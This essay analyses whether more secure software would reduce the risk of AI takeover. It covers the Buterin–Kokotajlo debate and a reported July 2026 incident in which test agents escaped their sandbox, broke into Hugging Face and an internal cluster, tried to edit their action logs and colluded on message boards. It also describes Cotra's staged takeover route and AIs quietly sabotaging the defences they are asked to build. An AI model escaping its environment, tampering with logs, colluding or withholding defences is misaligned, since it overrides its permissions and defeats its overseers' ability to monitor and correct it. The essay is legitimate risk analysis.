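Secure software would stop an AI that had to break into the systems it needed, but it would do little against an AI that people had already put in charge of those systems. The fullest public debate on the question took place in July 2025, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the AI 2027 scenario and several AI researchers replied.

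### Buterin's argument

In the scenario's bad ending, one AI becomes powerful enough to kill nearly everyone in a single attack. Buterin objects that the scenario lets this AI's abilities grow enormously while everybody else's defences hardly improve. The same ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world able to develop those cures could also defend itself far better than today's world can.

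His next premise is that security favours the defender in the long run. An attacker with the only superhuman tool for finding flaws will find many. Once developers have similar tools, they can search each version before releasing it, and attackers will find little that the developers missed.

Buterin expects some flaws to remain, either because people's intentions are hard to pin down or because nobody needs the program to be secure. He doesn't think either reason applies to flaws that would let an attacker take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". That seems right for a flaw that lets a stranger take over a water pump, but it is less convincing when the question is who should be allowed to operate the pump, because the answer depends on people's intentions.

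His evidence for the trend is thin. He cites a chart of falling bug rates, compiled by an AI research tool, and the spread of sandboxing. But he also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the chart. AI 2027 assumes a hundred million superintelligent copies working at thousands of times human speed, and if they couldn't write software without such flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to AI 2027, but it doesn't apply to a year when AI is already very good at breaking into software and few people have used it to fix the flaws.

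The last premise is that defenders don't have to win outright, because a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. Buterin's main example is an engineered disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut its spread fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold, so a disease that each patient would have passed to 15 people would reach fewer than one on average and die out.

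All of this depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Secure software meets only the second condition. For the third, Buterin suggests giving people AI advisers that are loyal to them, starting with politicians and officials. He calls his arguments speculative and says they get stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive.

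### Would the defences come in time?

Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, and that a rival with a friendly AI could foil any particular attack, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. In his picture, the leading companies absorb or squash their competitors during 2028, so nearly all the major new technology comes from AIs with the same misaligned goals.

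Even a surviving rival might be too far behind the leader. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. He invited Buterin to write an alternative scenario running to about 2035, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the protective tools, because nobody could build them before 2028 and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

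The AI researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months would matter little, because physical equipment takes years to roll out. If an attacker needed 24 months to build enough robots, a defender who started six months later would still have 18 months to respond.

This works for robots and air filters, but much less well for software, where an AI can use a lead within hours. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AISI network that GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older, never solved. A defender with the older model would have been badly outmatched, so software has to be secure before an AI gains such a lead.

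Opinion in 2026 partly supports both sides. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) also expect AI to favour defence "eventually, probably", especially for phones, browsers and major internet services. But they warn that there may first be a few years of constant hacks, because cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems won't all get patched in time. Buterin restated his optimism in his May essay on formal verification, which Bankless (2026) described as contrarian.

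Some recent forecasts leave less time to secure software, which both sides of the debate agree is worse for defence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that during 2025 three AI 2027 authors pushed back their estimates of when AI would outdo the best human programmers. Two of them, including Kokotajlo, moved their estimates earlier again in the first months of 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of AI takeover, objected that people rarely build defences before harm occurs. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had neither shut down risky virus research nor invested massively in fast defences.

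A partial defence against the problem in his chatbot example has since arrived, but only after deaths and a string of lawsuits. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports a study by the evaluation lab Transluce in which GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82 per cent of simulated chats, compared with about 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a similar pattern. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI puts hardening its research infrastructure first in its plan of action. It also finds that the safeguards already on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but it hadn't applied them to the test. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists a wider response of questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill to ban superintelligence, none of which had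 by itself made anything more secure.

Yudkowsky's rule has exceptions. Mozilla, for example, fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox before anyone was known to have exploited them. But Mozilla could repair its own product without asking anybody, while hardening a country's power grid requires money and agreement from many people who may not believe in the danger.

### Could an AI sabotage the defences it builds?

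The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that, in AI 2027, AIs would produce the defences, and the best AIs would all be on the same side. If a defence threatened their plan, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He thought having more AI companies might not help, because the companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

Davidson replied that sabotage could expose the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own 50. If the experts thought of an excellent defence that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back. It could then train the AI to stop, which might even remove the misalignment.

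Kokotajlo thought an AI could avoid suspicion fairly easily by working hard on many impressive projects and neglecting only the few that would stop it. He compared this with OpenAI, arguing that if its leaders really cared about preventing concentrated power, they would spend money on better ways to govern the company. They don't, but few people take that as proof of bad intentions, because there is no agreement that they obviously should spend it.

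Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison supported the opposite conclusion. He argued that OpenAI probably would change if the US government and most of civil society pressed it together, and that a company's staff have at least that much power over their own AI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI, but he was imagining a company where a few junior employees had doubts while the leaders trusted the AI and worried about China and terrorists instead. Davidson's test would work only if someone with the power to act on a bad result wanted to run it.

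The July incident makes the test look harder. OpenAI let outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine the records. Platformer reports that they found agents had repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their actions, mostly without success. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts. They noticed no specific lie, but they weren't confident they would have caught one and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

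Demski's objection is weakest for software, because people can check a proof without trusting its author. They have no such check for air filters or political advice. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects that people will eventually not bother to read AI-written code that comes with a proof. But an AI could still produce perfect proofs for unimportant programs and find reasons to leave the important ones until later.

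### Would one AI help people against another?

Buterin's argument relies on the world's second-strongest AI to build many of the defences. Carlsmith's earlier essay *Option control* examines the stronger claim that only a superintelligent AI could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. In either case, people need at least one powerful AI on their side.

Finnveden thinks that several misaligned AIs would be more likely to join forces, overthrow humanity and share the proceeds. Davidson replied that one defector would be enough to expose the rest. People could offer the defector a deal and uphold it in court, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have little reason to trust each other's promises. Finnveden put the chance that people would make a large enough offer at under 50 per cent, even if the offer would prevent a takeover.

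The agents' behaviour in July fits Finnveden's view better. They set up message boards and worked together, and some volunteered to end their own runs early to help the group. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a person to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none did. However, all the agents were OpenAI models, which may cooperate more readily with each other than with a rival company's models. Nobody had offered them anything for speaking up, either, so the incident doesn't test Davidson's proposal.

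### Access and authority

In the parcel locker example, security depends heavily on the type of attacker. Expiring codes stop a thief who has last week's code, but they don't stop a manager who is authorized to open any door, because the system has to accept the manager's orders to work properly.

Hardening software constrains an AI that lacks access, meaning one that has to defeat a control someone set up to keep it out. If an AI has authority, meaning people have given it permission to act, hardening can enforce limits on what it may do, but people have to set those limits first.

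Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin is that, in his scenario, both the company that built the AI and the US government trust it, so it can build factories and robots with their approval. He argues that France could secure its power grid and networks against superintelligent hacking and still lose, because it would then have to beat an army built by the world's two largest economies. Finnveden suggested that governments could use AIs from different companies in different military units, though he feared that those AIs would collude too.

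The AI's reliance on trust could also be a weakness. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, noted that the AI would have to stop people from discovering how to test whether an AI is trustworthy. If people had such a test, they could withhold authority from an AI that failed it, and the AI would have to break into systems instead.

The Hugging Face attack shows how an AI can get from one position to the other. The models had permission to take a hacking test, but their test environment had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says that they got out through a previously unknown flaw, then used further flaws and stolen login details to enter Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to cheat on the test and, as far as anyone can tell, had no aim of taking over the world.

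Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Computers treat an administrator's commands as legitimate, so the break-in gave the agents something close to authority. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI, though he doubted they had.

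Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression, and she was comparing the incident with the cheating that AI models were known for six months earlier. In the route to takeover she describes, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They then draw in newer models, interfere with the security and monitoring systems, and use the newer models to strengthen their position. She expected AI to be able to take the first step within about six months.

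Hardening could help most at that first step, because by the later ones the agents would be working from inside, with help from systems that the company relied on. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, also considers this kind of break-in and estimates how likely an AI would be to gain full control of the servers it runs on.

The incident therefore gives both sides evidence. It is one of the clearest examples of an AI escaping its developer's control, and it depended on software flaws and stolen credentials, which hardening can reduce. It seems to support Buterin's hope that defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own".

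But nobody knows what the agents would have done if the software had been secure. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, asks whether the AI would have deceived Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get what it wanted. If so, more secure software might only have changed the AI's method.

### How much might hardening reduce the risk?

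A simple model shows how much depends on these disagreements:

relative reduction = share × blocked × (1 − substitution)

- *Share* is the part of the AI's chance of success that depends on breaking into systems.
- *Blocked* is the fraction of those successes that hardening would prevent if the AI had no other route.
- *Substitution* is the fraction of the blocked attempts that succeed anyway, by another route.

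The AI in the earlier example could succeed with probability 0.30 by breaking in or 0.25 by deceiving people. If perfectly secure software forced it to switch to deception, substitution would be 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.83.

As an illustration, suppose that half of the AI's chance of success depends on intrusion, hardening blocks 60 per cent of that, and half of the blocked attempts succeed in another way:

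0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

Hardening would then make a takeover attempt 15 per cent less likely to succeed. A 10 per cent chance of success, for example, would fall to 8.5 per cent. The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured any of them for a takeover.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Reduction | Optimistic value | Reduction |
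|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.2 | 6% | 0.8 | 24% |
| Blocked | 0.13 | 3% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Substitution | 0.9 | 3% | 0.1 | 27% |

The values for *blocked* are the shares of the strongest and weakest attackers' successes that Rust prevented in the earlier kernel example. The other ranges are guesses.

Substitution changes the result most, by a factor of nine, because it is the input people know least about. The persuasion studies measured clicks, opinions and harmless favours, so they can't show how often an AI that had failed to break into a power company could persuade someone to let it in instead. The reduction is 0.3 per cent with all three pessimistic values and 58 per cent with all three optimistic ones.

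Pessimistic values for the inputs are also likely to occur together, because an AI that can get past hardened software is probably good at deceiving people.

The share of takeover risk that depends on intrusion varies with how much authority people give to AI. Suppose half of the risk comes from AIs without authority, which owe 90 per cent of their chance of success to intrusion, and half from trusted AIs, which owe it only 10 per cent. The overall share is then 0.5, as in the illustration. If trusted AIs came to account for 90 per cent of the risk, the share would fall to 0.18, and hardening would reduce the risk by only about 5 per cent. Hardening therefore removes a smaller proportion of the risk as people give AIs more power, and a larger proportion if rules keep AIs out of dangerous positions.

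### Deterrence, delay and stolen models

In the model, the number of attempts is fixed. If worse odds also made an AI 10 per cent less likely to try, the total reduction in the illustration would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.9, or 23.5 per cent. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might have little to lose and try anyway.

Hardening also gives developers more time. One answer in *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?* argues that this is the only way security helps. In one of its two cases, a prototype AI breaks out of a test before anyone notices it is misaligned. If the test environment had held, the developer could have found the problem and used the remaining time to work on it. The July incident, which happened years after the answer was written, was rather similar.

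Another answer is that secure software would take away an AI's best means of attack if the AI were superhuman at writing code but poor at controlling robots. Today's AI is also better at coding than at robotics. The AI could improve its robots, but that would require physical experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

An attack that takes more steps gives people more chances to notice it. If each step carries a 5 per cent chance of detection, independently of the others, an attack with 10 steps goes unnoticed 60 per cent of the time and one with 30 steps only 21 per cent of the time. Detection would be less likely if the AI could disable the alarms early on.

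An AI that can't break into a system may try to persuade people instead, but this can also expose it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and likely to be noticed, since anyone who refuses can report the approach. An AI that had to bribe an engineer would have shown its intentions to at least one person. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* finds this argument more convincing than their report's trust in measures such as disconnecting computers from networks, which human attackers have already overcome.

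Better security also makes AI models harder to steal. In the other case from the answer about buying time, a leading developer pauses close to a dangerous level of ability, but a thief takes the unfinished AI and runs it. Preventing that theft would preserve the pause.

Buterin thinks defence fails when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants powerful AI to spread. Kokotajlo agrees that opposing open models becomes riskier on that view. Guarding a model closely against theft is awkward for Buterin's position, because it protects the leader's advantage as well as the public. But theft seems a poor way to keep a balance of power, because the model goes to whoever is best at stealing.

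### Possible costs

Secure software could make people too confident. A company might prove that its AI can't escape from a virtual machine and then feel safe letting the same AI run its research. If better security led companies to give AI more authority, AI could have more opportunities to attempt a takeover. In the illustration, where hardening lowers an attempt's chance of success by 15 per cent, about 18 per cent more attempts would cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

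Security work done now may also not last. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* suggests that AI developers might have to rebuild their systems quickly during a period of very fast AI progress. Developers now accept slower systems to save their researchers' time, which would make less sense once AIs did the research. The essay describes the size of these changes as quite uncertain. If they are large, a developer could spend years securing its infrastructure and then have to replace it in a hurry when security matters most.

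Giving more people tools that find software flaws also helps attackers. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier argues that developers can't separate the defensive uses from the offensive ones, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it take the same knowledge. He expects small open models without safeguards to spread regardless of what the large companies do, and thinks that having company models report malicious requests would delay the problem by a few months at best.

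Restricting the tools can also make software harder to secure. Willison (2026), a software developer, calls the July incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models has this effect. OpenAI's agents had used an unreleased model, while Hugging Face investigated with open models. The case for sharing the tools is stronger for takeover than for crime, because a misaligned AI doesn't need anyone to share them with it.

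Hardening can even help rogue AIs. In Cotra's scenario, rogue agents harden the machines they have taken over, which would make it more difficult for the company to retake those machines.

An AI that hardens systems also learns a lot about them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes the company using its most advanced models to search its own systems continuously for ways in, so that staff can close them before attackers find them. A misaligned model could leave some of these ways in out of its report, as it could with software flaws.
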